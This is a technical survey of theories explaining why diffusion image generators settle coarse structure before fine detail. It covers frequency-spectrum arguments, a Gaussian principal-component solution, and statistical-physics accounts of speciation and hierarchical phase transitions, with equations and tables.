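Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrum Matching*, drop the assumption of a linear denoiser. They consider how much squared error a denoiser can remove at one frequency, compared with always guessing zero. The best denoiser must remove at least as much as the Wiener filter does, which is P(f)·s/(1+s), and it cannot remove more than the wave's whole power, P(f). For a low frequency f₁ with SNR s₁, the guaranteed gain is therefore at least as large as everything available at a higher frequency f₂ whenever

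$$f_2 \ge \left(1+\frac{1}{s_1}\right)^{1/a} f_1$$

With an exponent of 2, f₂ has to be at least 1.4 times f₁ if s₁ is 1, and about 10 times f₁ if s₁ is 0.01.

This inequality holds for any denoiser and any distribution of images with a power-law spectrum, but it implies little about timing. High frequencies have less power, so the inequality would hold even if a denoiser had already recovered the fine detail perfectly. It mainly explains why most of a denoiser's improvement comes from low frequencies.

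The same caution applies to one of the paper's measurements on JiT, a model that generates 256 × 256 images directly in pixels. Frequencies below about 26 cycles make up 3.2 per cent of the waves and account for 95 per cent of the reduction in error, but they also have 91 per cent of the variance the model could explain. The paper's other finding, that low frequencies remain predictable at higher noise levels than high ones, bears more directly on the order.

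*Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) measures how closely each frequency band of the endpoint estimate matches the same band of the finished image over the course of a run, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The low-frequency bands approach 1 early, while the high-frequency bands improve gradually and reach it only at the end. Because the scale is relative to each band's own final power, the low power of high frequencies cannot produce this result by itself.

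### Shrinking an image moves it in time

Hwang, Park and Jo (2024), in *Resolution Chromatography of Diffusion Models*, reach a similar conclusion without using the Fourier transform. They start from the averaging effect that makes large images look less noisy: replacing each 2 × 2 block of pixels with its average keeps about the same contrast but raises the SNR by a factor of four. The result looks like a small image at a less noisy timestep τ, which satisfies

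$$\mathrm{SNR}(\tau) = 4\,\mathrm{SNR}(t)$$

A noisy image therefore contains smaller versions of itself that are further along in generation. On the linear path, a 512 × 512 image at t = 0.9 contains the following:

| Size of the averaged version | Equivalent timestep |
|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 0.90 |
| 256 × 256 | 0.82 |
| 128 × 128 | 0.69 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.53 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.36 |

The assumption that averaging preserves contrast serves the same purpose here as the power law. If the image were white noise, averaging would weaken it as much as it weakens the added noise, and the small versions would have no advantage.

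Hwang and colleagues tested the equivalence by using a face model trained on 32 × 32 images as part of a model for larger images, with a second network supplying the missing detail. The combination worked when they gave the small model the shifted timestep and rescaled its input. Without the shift, it could not remove the noise.

They also used the equivalence to calculate how fast each resolution should emerge at each timestep, a quantity they call resolution chromatography. This rate depends only on the noise schedule. Changing the schedule changes when the resolutions appear but not their order, and two schedules give the same result wherever their noise levels match.

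To test this, Hwang and colleagues used DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works on pixels. They took the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt and split it by resolution. The coarse parts dominated early and the fine parts late, broadly as they had calculated. They describe the check as indirect because it measures the prompt's influence rather than the emerging image. They suggest that the remaining mismatches come from imperfect training and from the uneven spread of power across frequencies in real images, which their calculation ignores.

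### Blurring instead of adding noise

If noise produces the coarse-to-fine order only by hiding detail, a process that removes detail directly should produce the same order. Rissanen and colleagues built a model whose forward process removes detail by following the heat equation, which describes how heat spreads through a material. Applied to brightness, the equation blurs the image until only a flat average colour is left. Each wave in the image fades at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency, so a wave of twice the frequency fades four times as fast.

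The forward process also adds a very small amount of noise, without which the reverse process would be unstable. To generate an image, the model starts from an almost uniform colour and alternates between sharpening slightly and adding a little fresh noise. The fresh noise supplies the new content. Without it, the model only sharpens the starting image into a shape.

When Rissanen and colleagues split runs at different points, early splits changed the large-scale structure and later ones made smaller and smaller changes. The model is built to generate from coarse to fine, but its images are much worse than those of ordinary diffusion models. On CIFAR-10 its FID (a standard measure of distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) was 18.96, compared with 3.17 for the model of Ho and colleagues. Rissanen and colleagues note that their network design was developed for standard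 diffusion and may not suit deblurring. Still, the result suggests that a coarse-to-fine order alone does not explain why diffusion models work well.

### Weighting frequencies for human eyes

Dieleman has a different explanation for diffusion models' success, which builds on the order of frequencies. Kingma and Gao (2023) show in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* that all commonly used diffusion losses sum the same basic training objective over all noise levels and differ only in how much weight they give each level. If each noise level corresponds to a range of frequencies, these weights also determine how much each frequency counts in training.

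People are much more sensitive to some spatial frequencies than to others, so a loss that treats all frequencies alike would waste training on detail that nobody sees. Dieleman argues that the weighting makes the diffusion loss a kind of perceptual loss. He believes that this and classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, largely explain the success of diffusion models on images. *Perceptually Aligning Representations of Music via Noise-Augmented Autoencoders* (2025) adds that common losses and schedules favour intermediate noise levels, so models do best at frequencies that are not too high, where human perception is more sensitive.

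Some of the earlier evidence fits this view well. Most of the bits in Ho and colleagues' compression experiment encoded faint detail, and Choi and colleagues got better images by giving low noise levels less weight.

However, in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) match standard diffusion on common image benchmarks with a forward process that corrupts all frequencies at the same rate. Noise levels then no longer correspond to frequencies, so weighting the noise levels differently cannot favour the frequencies that people see best. If such weighting were the main reason diffusion models succeed, this change should have made the images noticeably worse.

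### How loose the link is

Dieleman notes that the relation between noise levels and frequencies holds only on average over many images. The spectrum of a single photograph is not a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic plot, and its power may rise again at some higher frequency. Because there is no sharp boundary between visible and hidden waves, he describes the process as, at best, a very smooth approximation to the autoregression of language models. He finds no power law for sound waveforms.

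Esteves and Makadia (2026) show in *Spectrally-Guided Diffusion Noise Schedules* how much individual images differ. One of their examples has so little low-frequency power that the cosine schedule has destroyed it by t = 0.5. Another has so much fine detail that the same schedule barely changes it at t = 0.1.

They therefore fit a power law to each training image and choose its noise levels to match. To generate an image, their method first picks a plausible spectrum for the requested class. On 256 × 256 ImageNet images, their smaller model reached an FID of 1.42 in 256 steps, compared with 1.68 in 512 steps for the same network with a standard schedule. This gain supports the frequency account, which predicts that noise levels outside an image's own range are wasted. It also means a single curve for f_max can be quite inaccurate for any particular image.

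The highest detectable frequency depends heavily on the threshold, a choice Dieleman calls quite arbitrary. At t = 0.9 in the worked example, it is 11 cycles with a threshold of 1, 35 with 0.1, and 111 with 0.01.

A threshold for single waves can't determine when a feature becomes predictable, because a network can combine weak evidence from many waves. Suppose only two finished images are possible and they differ in 10,000 fine waves, each with an SNR of 0.01. No single wave is enough to tell the images apart, but together the waves give an SNR of 100, which is more than enough. Combining waves hardly helps with grass or hair, where the number of possible arrangements is enormous. But if a feature has only a few likely versions, such as a dog's eyes being open or shut, a network may be able to predict it while every wave that distinguishes the versions is still below the threshold.

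## The view that features appear in order of their variance

The frequency account treats each wave separately, but many waves in an image change together. When a person turns their head, the soft shading across the face and the sharp outlines of the nose and jaw both change. Wang and Vastola base their account on such joint changes. They argue that a feature appears early if it varies a lot across the training images, and that low frequencies usually come first because they vary most.

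### Directions of variation

Averaging a large set of portraits gives a mean face, μ. The covariance matrix, Σ, records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together around that mean. Principal component analysis turns this matrix into principal directions, u_k, which are image-sized patterns such as "lighter on the left, darker on the right". Any portrait in the set is the mean face plus some amount of each pattern, and the amounts of different patterns are uncorrelated. The variance λ_k measures how much the amount of pattern k varies across portraits.

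Grouping waves in this way can change when they become detectable. In the earlier example of two images that differ in 10,000 fine waves, those waves always change together, so they form one principal direction whose variance and SNR are 10,000 times those of a single wave.

The frequency account is a special case of this one. *Designing Scheduling for Diffusion Models via Spectral Analysis* (Benita, Elad and Keshet, 2025) assumes that the data have the same statistics at every position. Under this assumption, the principal directions are the waves of the Fourier transform, and their variances are the power at each frequency. Portraits do not meet this condition, because eyes and mouths tend to be in the same places.

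### The exact solution for Gaussian data

Wang and Vastola work out what happens if the images follow a Gaussian distribution, so that the amount of each pattern follows its own bell curve. They assume a perfect denoiser and a deterministic sampler with infinitely small steps. Let c_k(t) be the amount of pattern k in the noisy state, measured from its average at that timestep. For a run that starts from pure noise, their solution simplifies to

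$$c_k(t) = z_k\,\sqrt{\sigma(t)^2 + \lambda_k\,\alpha(t)^2}$$

Here z_k is the amount of the pattern in the starting noise. The square root is the standard deviation of c_k across all noisy images at that timestep. The σ² term comes from the noise and the λ_kα² term from the image. A run that starts 1.5 standard deviations above average in some direction therefore stays 1.5 standard deviations above average, while the standard deviation changes from 1 to √λ_k.

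The endpoint estimate contains a different amount of the pattern:

$$\hat{c}_k(t) = z_k\,\frac{\alpha(t)\,\lambda_k}{\sqrt{\sigma(t)^2 + \lambda_k\,\alpha(t)^2}}$$

Dividing this by the final amount, z_k√λ_k, shows how much of the feature is already in the estimate. If s = λ_kα²/σ² is the SNR along the direction, the fraction is √(s/(1+s)). It starts at 0, when the estimate is the mean image, and rises along an S-shaped curve to 1. Wang and Vastola place the feature's emergence at

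$$\sigma(t) = \alpha(t)\,\sqrt{\lambda_k}$$

At this point, s is 1 and the estimate contains 71 per cent of the final amount. The Wiener filter keeps half of a wave at this SNR.

Real images vary very little along most patterns of random speckle. The endpoint estimate stays at zero in these directions, so it looks like a blurry picture without noise. The noisy state keeps its speckle until the end. In *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2025) call this speckle a "veil of noise" that hides features the run has already determined.

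### Three features with different variances

If α² + σ² = 1, a feature with variance λ emerges when α = 1/√(1+λ). For variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, α is about 0.10, 0.71 and 0.995. The table shows how much of each feature the endpoint estimate contains at those points, and the corresponding timesteps in the linear schedule.

| Timestep | α | Variance 100 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
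| t = 0.67 | 0.10 | 71% | 10% | 1% |
| t = 0.26 | 0.71 | 99.5% | 71% | 10% |
| t = 0.03 | 0.995 | 100% | 99.5% | 71% |

The order is clear here because each variance is 100 times the next. Two features whose variances differ by a factor of two would emerge almost together. Real datasets have a continuous range of variances, so the theory predicts a long series of overlapping changes with no separate layout and detail stages.

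### What a change at a given step does to the image

The same solution shows what happens if someone alters the noisy state partway through a run. Between that step and the end, every amount along direction k is multiplied by the same factor, so a small added amount δ changes the finished image by

$$\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_k}{\sigma(t)^2 + \lambda_k\,\alpha(t)^2}}$$

For the three features above, the multipliers are as follows:

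| When the change is made | Variance 100 | Variance 1 | Variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (α = 0) | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| α = 0.10 | 7.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.71 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| α = 0.995 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| End (α = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the change is a burst of random noise, it has about the same strength in every direction. A burst at the start has 100 times as much effect along the high-variance direction as along the low-variance one, so the finished picture differs mainly in layout and other broad features. A burst near the end affects all three directions about equally, and because fine patterns far outnumber coarse ones, the difference looks like a change of texture. Wang and Vastola use this to explain why the faces generated by Ho and colleagues differed broadly when the sampling runs split early and only in detail when they split late.

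The multipliers depend partly on whether the model shrinks the image as it adds noise. For models that don't, Wang and Vastola's 2025 summary gives the factor √(λ/(σ²+λ)), which rises towards 1 for every feature as the noise falls but never exceeds it. The tenfold amplification at the start therefore comes from the way models that do shrink the image scale their state. The ratio between features at a given SNR is the same under both conventions, so the prediction about which features a change affects most holds for both.

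A change can also be measured relative to the noise already present. Adding k times the current noise amplitude moves the finished feature by k/√(1+s) of its own standard deviation. This shift is k for every feature at the start, falls to 0.71k at the feature's emergence point, and then approaches zero. By this measure, layout and texture features are equally easy to change at the start, but layout features become hard to change much sooner.

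A feature is still far from fixed when it emerges. With Gaussian data, 1/(1+s) of its variance remains undecided across restarts from a given noisy state. This fraction is half at the emergence point and falls to 1 per cent only when the SNR is about 100 times higher. The feature with a variance of 100 emerges at t = 0.67 but is not 99 per cent settled until about t = 0.26.

Wang and Vastola tested the prediction about directions in Stable Diffusion. They changed the noisy state at different steps, either along a principal component of the network's outputs during the run or along a random pattern. Changes along the principal component altered the finished picture much more, as measured by the perceptual distance LPIPS. The effect of the random pattern faded over the run, as the theory predicts for directions in which images hardly vary. Some of the stronger changes turned one object into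 another, such as an apple into a teddy bear.

### What happens with a limited number of steps

Real samplers take a limited number of steps, and Benita and colleagues extend the Gaussian solution to cover them. The published version of their paper, *Spectral Analysis of Diffusion Models with Application to Schedule Design* (2025), describes the whole run as a transfer function, meaning a formula for how strongly the sampler amplifies each component of the starting noise. For the deterministic sampler, a step from timestep t to a cleaner timestep s multiplies a component with variance λ by

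$$G = \frac{\alpha(s)\,\alpha(t)\,\lambda + \sigma(s)\,\sigma(t)}{\alpha(t)^2\,\lambda + \sigma(t)^2}$$

The transfer function is the product of these factors over all the steps. A perfect sampler would give √λ, but a sampler with few steps gives less, so its images vary too little.

A single step from pure noise to a clean image gives G = 0, because the sampler outputs the mean image. Adding one stop at α = 0.71 gives G = λ/(1+λ). The feature with a variance of 1 then has half the spread it should have, and the features with variances of 100 and 0.01 have a tenth of theirs. The best single stop for a feature is always at its emergence point, so no one stop suits all three.

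This explains why the best schedule depends on the data. Benita and colleagues searched numerically for the schedule that brings the generated distribution closest to the real one. The schedules they found had more steps early in generation when the variances were large and more steps late when they were small. For data with a variance of 1 in every direction, the search produced the cosine schedule, whose designers had chosen it by rule of thumb.

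In a test on a trained network that generates short piano clips, a schedule from this method reproduced the covariance of real recordings better than the standard schedules did with the same number of steps. The advantage shrank as the number of steps grew. The test measured only covariance, which the method optimises, so it doesn't show that the generated clips sounded better.

### How well the Gaussian solution predicts real models

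The formulas predict a whole run from the starting noise and the mean and covariance of the training images, without a neural network. Wang and Vastola made such predictions for models trained on MNIST handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and CelebA-HQ faces, and compared them with the networks' actual runs from the same noise.

On CIFAR-10, the prediction stays close until about t = 0.6 and then diverges. The predicted final images have roughly the right layout, but their edges and other fine details are less accurate. A formula that contains no information about objects can therefore predict much of the layout from the starting noise.

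The formula works early because noise blurs the differences between datasets. At very low SNR, the weights on the training images in the endpoint estimate are almost equal, and a first-order approximation gives

$$\hat{x}_0 \approx \mu + \frac{\alpha^2}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma\left(\frac{x_t}{\alpha} - \mu\right)$$

When the noise is much larger than the total spread of the data, only the data's mean and covariance affect the score, whatever the individual images look like. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models*, Wang and Vastola (2024) found that the Gaussian formula, which uses only the mean and covariance, also works well at considerably lower noise. They suggest that the smoothness of real data helps.

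With better-trained models, the predicted CIFAR-10 path stayed accurate until the noise-to-image ratio σ/α fell to about 1.9. That corresponds to t = 0.39 on the linear schedule, so the earlier figure of 0.6 is not a precise boundary. For 64 × 64 images of human and animal faces, the prediction failed at a ratio of about 4.4. Much of this difference may come from image size, because by the averaging argument a ratio of 4.4 in the larger images is comparable to 2.2 in CIFAR-10.

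If the formula is accurate early on, a sampler can use it to jump to an intermediate state and call the network only from there. Wang and Vastola skipped up to 40 per cent of the initial steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without much visible change. On CelebA-HQ, skipping more than about 20 per cent caused visible distortions. They suspect the covariance was poorly estimated, because each 256 × 256 image has 196,608 values and there are far fewer training images. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that, on average, estimating covariance from limited data has the same effect on a linear denoiser as raising its assumed noise level, so the denoiser suppresses weak features too much. Image size probably also matters, since larger images leave the Gaussian phase at an earlier timestep.

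The results for one of the better-trained CIFAR-10 models show how far the shortcut can go:

| σ/α when the network takes over | Network calls | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (nothing skipped) | 35 | 1.96 |
| 12.9 | 25 | 1.93 |
| 5.3 | 21 | 2.12 |
| 3.3 | 19 | 3.21 |
| 1.1 | 15 | 23.95 |

Wang and Vastola also compared the Gaussian formula with the network's score, which is the difference between the endpoint estimate and the noisy image, divided by the noise power. The formula explains more than 99 per cent of the score's variance whenever σ/α is above 1.08, yet the last row shows that starting the network at a ratio of 1.1 gives very poor images. The score is easy to match at high noise because it consists mostly of the noise to be removed. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and σ/α is 10, a denoiser that always guesses a blank grey image would also explain about 99 per cent of the variance. The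 skipping experiments are better evidence because they are judged by the images produced.

Wang and Vastola also found that two dimensions account for 99.54 per cent of the variance along a typical sampling path in Stable Diffusion, and 99.98 per cent in the CelebA-HQ model. The Gaussian solution predicts such nearly flat paths. *Geometric regularity in deterministic sampling dynamics of diffusion-based generative models* (2025) uses their regular shape to choose better timesteps. But any cross-fade from noise to an image would also be flat, so the flatness is weak evidence about the order of features.

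In the Gaussian solution, reversing the sign of the starting noise reverses the sign of every z_k, so the new image should differ from the mean in the opposite way to the original. Wang and Vastola's 2025 summary cites an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which reversing the noise flipped broad attributes of generated people, changing a white man to a black woman, for example.

### What variance explains that frequency does not

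Head orientation has no single frequency, because turning a head changes both broad shading and sharp edges. It can still have a high variance, since it changes much of the picture and differs between portraits. Wang and Vastola list it with gender and skin colour among the facial features that vary most, and glasses and the texture of skin and hair among those that vary less. Its high variance would explain why it appears early. The ranking comes from Wang and Ponce's study of GANs, an older kind of image generator, so it is indirect evidence about the data behind these diffusion models.

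Variance also explains why the first endpoint estimate shows a generic face. Features that all the portraits share have almost no variance, even if they have a lot of low-frequency power. They are therefore part of the mean, and the model can predict them without information from the noisy state. The frequency account is based only on when each wave rises above the noise, so it does not distinguish shared features from those that differ between images.

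On this view, the same feature should appear at different denoising steps in models trained on different datasets. Head orientation should appear later in a model trained on passport photographs, where everyone faces the camera, than in one trained on holiday snapshots, even if the two datasets have similar power spectra.

In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) find that covariance also governs the order and speed with which a model learns features during training. They suggest that stopping training early could leave details wrong. Poor detail in a generated image may therefore result from too little training, even if the denoising steps follow the expected order.

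### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

A linear denoiser can generate only a Gaussian distribution. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) shows that a linear model therefore generates the same thing for two visibly different datasets with the same mean and covariance. Suppose half of a set of portraits face left and half face right, with none in between. In the Gaussian solution, orientation varies continuously and is most likely to be near the middle, so the linear model would often produce an image with both poses overlaid, which a real model avoids.

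Glasses pose a similar problem, because a person either wears them or doesn't. This may be why the faces that Ho and colleagues blended changed smoothly in pose and skin tone but not in eyewear. The Gaussian solution cannot describe a sudden choice between two kinds of image, because every feature in it emerges gradually.

The Gaussian solution also treats the features as independent, so the amount of one pattern never affects the amount of another. In a real model, however, once the image is going to be a horse, some backgrounds and textures become more likely. Wang and Vastola found that a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each CIFAR-10 class, predicted the final images slightly better than a single Gaussian. They could not make such numerical predictions for Stable Diffusion because they had no easy way to obtain the distribution of images that fit a given prompt.

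Part of the variance account holds without the Gaussian assumption. For any distribution of images and a perfect denoiser, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, use the identity

$$J = \frac{\alpha(t)}{\sigma(t)^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t)$$

The Jacobian J describes how the endpoint estimate responds to a small change in the noisy image. The covariance on the right covers only the clean images that could have produced that noisy image, so the estimate responds most strongly in the directions in which those images differ most. This covariance is the same for every noisy image at a given timestep if the data is Gaussian, but with real data it can depend on the noisy image, so the most changeable features may differ from one run to another.

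Graikos and colleagues measured these responses in three ImageNet models. The models that generated better images responded more strongly, especially in the early and middle steps, although the three models' denoising errors were hard to tell apart. Training that strengthened the main responses also improved the generated images.

In *Spectral Guidance for Flexible and Efficient Control of Diffusion Models*, Moreira, Marques and colleagues (2026) train a network to find the few features of an image that remain informative as noise increases. Such a feature can be any function of the image, so it is not limited to linear patterns, the fixed patterns of light and dark that a model adds to a mean.

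## The view that image content is decided in sudden transitions

A third account of the coarse-to-fine order borrows from statistical physics and starts from the either-or choices that the Gaussian solution leaves out, such as whether an animal is a dog or a cat. Its supporters argue that during a run, each choice becomes fixed within its own narrow range of noise levels. The choices concern levels of meaning, such as the kind of object or its parts, rather than frequency bands.

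### A choice between two images

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, begin with a dataset of two one-pixel images, with values −1 and +1, that are equally common. For this dataset the endpoint estimate is

$$\hat{x}_0 = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha(t)\,x_t}{\sigma(t)^2}\right)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the noisy state is 0.3, slightly on the positive side. The table compares the estimate with the one for Gaussian data that have the same mean and variance, in a process with α² + σ² = 1.

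| α | Estimate, two images | Estimate, Gaussian data | Chance that a restart ends at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 66% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 | over 99.9% |

The two estimates agree when the noise is heavy. As the noise falls, the same small lead of 0.3 begins to imply a nearly certain outcome if there are only two images, but for Gaussian data it still implies a value of about 0.3.

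Raya and Ambrogioni then ask what happens to a state close to zero, midway between the images. With a random sampler, the average step leads back towards zero as long as α is below

$$\sqrt{\sqrt{2}-1} \approx 0.64$$

so chance displacements die out. Above this value the average step leads away from zero, and a small displacement grows until the state reaches one of the two images. The noise added around the critical point therefore has the most influence on the outcome. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. A cooling magnet is the standard example: the laws of physics favour no direction, but below a critical temperature the magnet ends up pointing in one.

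The critical point corresponds to an SNR of 0.71, or about t = 0.29 on the linear schedule. Other definitions give slightly different values, such as an SNR of 1 if the critical point is where the distribution of noisy states changes from one peak to two. In this example, a deterministic sampler has no critical point of this kind, because its runs never cross zero.

For larger datasets, Raya and Ambrogioni show that the midpoint must lose its stability in at least one direction if the images average to zero and all have the same overall magnitude. They tested the idea on five image datasets by starting runs late from pure noise. Image quality stayed roughly constant up to a certain starting point and then fell sharply, as they predicted. Starting late from a suitable Gaussian distribution also helped fast samplers. With ten steps on CIFAR-10, one sampler's FID improved from 43.35 to 28.77.

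These results do not establish symmetry breaking as the cause. Wang and Vastola also skipped early steps without much harm, and they justified this with the Gaussian solution, which involves no symmetry breaking.

### The speciation time

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, predict when the split happens in data with many dimensions and two distinct classes. They measure time on a clock u for which α = e^(−u), so u is 0 for a clean image and about 5 for nearly pure noise. Let Λ be the variance of the data along the first principal direction, which they assume separates the classes. Noise hides the difference between the classes once Λα² falls to about 1, and this happens at

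$$u_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \Lambda$$

They call u_S the speciation time, by analogy with one species splitting into two. For 64 × 64 photographs from the LSUN collection, Λ is 60.52 and u_S is 2.05, which is about t = 0.64 on the linear schedule. For two classes of CIFAR-10, Λ is 16.72 and u_S is 1.41, or about t = 0.53. Georgiev and colleagues' CIFAR-10 horse became settled in the same region, between t = 0.65 and t = 0.5.

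Image size affects the result as the averaging argument predicts. For photographs of pandas and seashores, Λ is 3.05 at 16 × 16 pixels and 12.11 at 32 × 32. Quadrupling the number of pixels almost quadruples the variance, so the larger images reach speciation at a noisier timestep.

To test the formula, Biroli and colleagues trained models on five two-class datasets, copied the noisy state partway through a run, and let the two copies finish with different random noise. They used a classifier to check whether both copies ended in the same class. Agreement rose from 50 per cent, the chance level, to 100 per cent as the copy was made later in the run. When they divided time by each dataset's predicted u_S, the agreement curves for very different datasets looked much alike.

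The formula is almost the same as the condition for emergence in the Gaussian solution, λα² = σ², because σ is close to 1 when the noise is heavy. The two accounts therefore agree on when the strongest feature appears but differ on how quickly it becomes fixed. The next table gives the chance that two copies agree, for two clusters in many dimensions and for a Gaussian feature whose sign serves as its "class". The first column of percentages follows from a formula in Biroli and colleagues, and the second from the Gaussian solution.

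| SNR, relative to speciation | Two clusters | Gaussian feature |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 60% | 56% |
| Equal | 78% | 67% |
| 4 times | 97% | 80% |
| 16 times | over 99.9% | 89% |

A Gaussian feature can always lie near zero, where a little noise changes its sign. Clusters leave that middle region empty, so the class becomes fixed much sooner. Even so, at the speciation time, more than one in five pairs of copies still end up in different classes.

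Biroli and colleagues also predict a later transition, called collapse, after which a model that fits its training data perfectly moves each sample toward one particular training image. To avoid collapse, such a model would need a number of training images that grows exponentially with their dimension. Real models avoid it by learning a smoother approximation instead of fitting the data perfectly. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same sequence of regimes in models of discrete data.

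*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that speciation does not require classes with different averages, and that a split into two equal clusters on either side of a midpoint is atypical. More often, a new stable state appears beside the existing one, in what mathematicians call a fold.

### Choices within choices

A real dataset has many classes, some much more alike than others. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) analyse this case with forward-backward experiments, in which they add noise to an image and then denoise it.

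One of their examples has four clusters on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100, each with a standard deviation of 1. The clusters form two close pairs that are far apart. After a little noise, denoising returns a point to its own cluster. More noise hides the 200-unit gap within each pair but not the 29,800-unit gap between the pairs, so denoising returns the point to a random cluster in the same pair. Heavy noise hides both gaps, and the point can end up in any of the four clusters.

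Li and Chen prove that such intermediate ranges exist for mixtures of well-behaved clusters. Suppose the clusters are photographs of cats with different coats, among many other animals. The range begins when the noise hides the differences between the cats, and it ends when cats start to overlap with other animals. On the clock u, the main terms of the two limits are

$$\ln(\text{largest distance within the group}) \quad\text{and}\quad \ln(\text{smallest distance to the rest})$$

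For one of the close pairs in the example, these are 5.3 and 10.3, although the full bounds are narrower. If the groups nest inside larger groups, the proof gives a sequence of such ranges. Generation then settles the largest group first and the smallest last.

Measurements on trained models fit this view. In *Diffusion Models for High-Dimensional Clustered Data* (2026), for runs that end in a dog, an aeroplane stops being a possible outcome at a lower SNR than a cat does. Khilar found that "vehicle or animal" is settled before the kind of animal, and that the network itself has little effect on the timing. The model settles the class as its data would imply, except that it generates some classes too often. Correcting the class proportions removes the difference.

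Li and Chen also ran forward-backward experiments on 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, to label each picture. As the noise rose from t = 0.96 to 0.98, the share of pictures that kept the original type of background fell by 25 per cent. The size of the car changed between 0.94 and 0.98, and its colour changed less abruptly, between 0.90 and 0.94. Because generation removes noise, the car's colour is decided after its background and size. In portraits of laboratory technicians, the share that kept the original gender fell from over 80 per cent to about 50 per cent between t = 0.80 and 0.84.

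Both experiments sort pictures into a few categories, which can make a gradual change look like a jump. Car size, for example, is continuous, but CLIP reduced it to small, medium or big. Li and Chen acknowledge that their theorems do not cover continuous features. As noise increases, an orange car should turn red or yellow before it turns purple, which a theory of separate clusters cannot describe.

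### What survives when the class changes

*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, 2024) presents the most serious challenge to the order described so far, in which broad categories settle before narrow ones. It reports forward-backward experiments on photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The 256 × 256 model used receives no class label, so only the noisy image could keep the result in its original class.

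With little noise, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. Around the middle of the noising process, the class changed abruptly, but the new pictures kept parts of the old ones. A leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and with more noise it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. A dog's paws and ears reappeared on a jaguar, and a sofa's armrests were shaped like the headlights of the car it replaced.

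To measure this, Sclocchi and colleagues passed the original and regenerated pictures through ConvNeXt, a network trained to classify photographs. Its early layers respond to small local features, and its last layer gives a score for each class. They computed the cosine similarity between the two pictures' activations at every layer for 10,000 photographs, ten from each class. The similarity is 1 when the activations have the same pattern and about 0 when they are unrelated.

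The early layers changed first, and they changed smoothly as the noise increased. The class scores stayed similar for longer, then their similarity dropped sharply near the midpoint, where the curves crossed. Beyond that point, the two pictures were most similar in the early layers. Three networks of another design gave the same pattern.

In Sclocchi and colleagues' pictures, the kind of animal is lost while the ears remain. This is a problem for a plain coarse-to-fine account, in which noise destroys fine details first and a heavily noised photograph should keep its most general properties longest. Sclocchi and colleagues explicitly disagree with Ho and colleagues, who had concluded that heavy noise preserves only large-scale features. The same experiment implies that, during generation, the noisy state can favour a certain pair of ears before it favours any animal.

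Modeling the data as two clusters cannot explain the result. Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on a mixture of two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions, with a small network trained to tell them apart. The class again changed at a characteristic noise level, but the activations in every layer changed with the class, and the curves never crossed.

However, the similarity scores are weaker evidence than the crossing suggests. The early layers also respond to colour, and the scores compare the pictures position by position, so a brown patch that stays in the same place would keep the similarity high even if no ear or paw remained. The claim about parts of objects therefore rests mainly on the example pictures.

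### A model of images built from parts

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the pattern with an artificial dataset called the Random Hierarchy Model, which works like a simple grammar. A class label expands into a short string of symbols, each of those expands into another string, and so on down to the bottom level, which represents the visible image. Similarly, a leopard consists of a head, paws and other parts, and the head consists of ears, eyes and a mouth. Each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, chosen at random when the grammar is set up, but no two symbols share an expansion.

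The main example has 32 symbols, each with 8 possible expansions into pairs, and 10 levels, which gives 1,024 symbols in the bottom row. The grammar allows 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs, a fraction f of one quarter. Because the rules form a tree, a procedure called belief propagation can compute the exact probability of each symbol at every level, given the noisy bottom row, without a neural network.

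Let p be the probability that this procedure gives to the correct symbol at one level. On average, the probability one level higher is

$$p' = \frac{p^2 + f q\,(1-p^2)}{p^2 + f\,(1-p^2)}$$

The term p² is the weight of the correct pair. The wrong pairs have a combined weight of 1 − p², but the grammar rules out three quarters of them, so only f(1 − p²) remains. The number q, about 0.03 here, is the chance that a wrong pair still leads to the right parent. Applying the formula repeatedly shows what happens on the way up:

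| Levels above the bottom | Starting from p = 0.35 | Starting from p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| 10 (the class) | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The threshold is about 0.29. Above it, each level corrects some of the errors from the levels beneath it, and the class is nearly certain. At lower values, the errors accumulate until the class can only be guessed at random from 32. The change becomes more abrupt as the number of levels increases.

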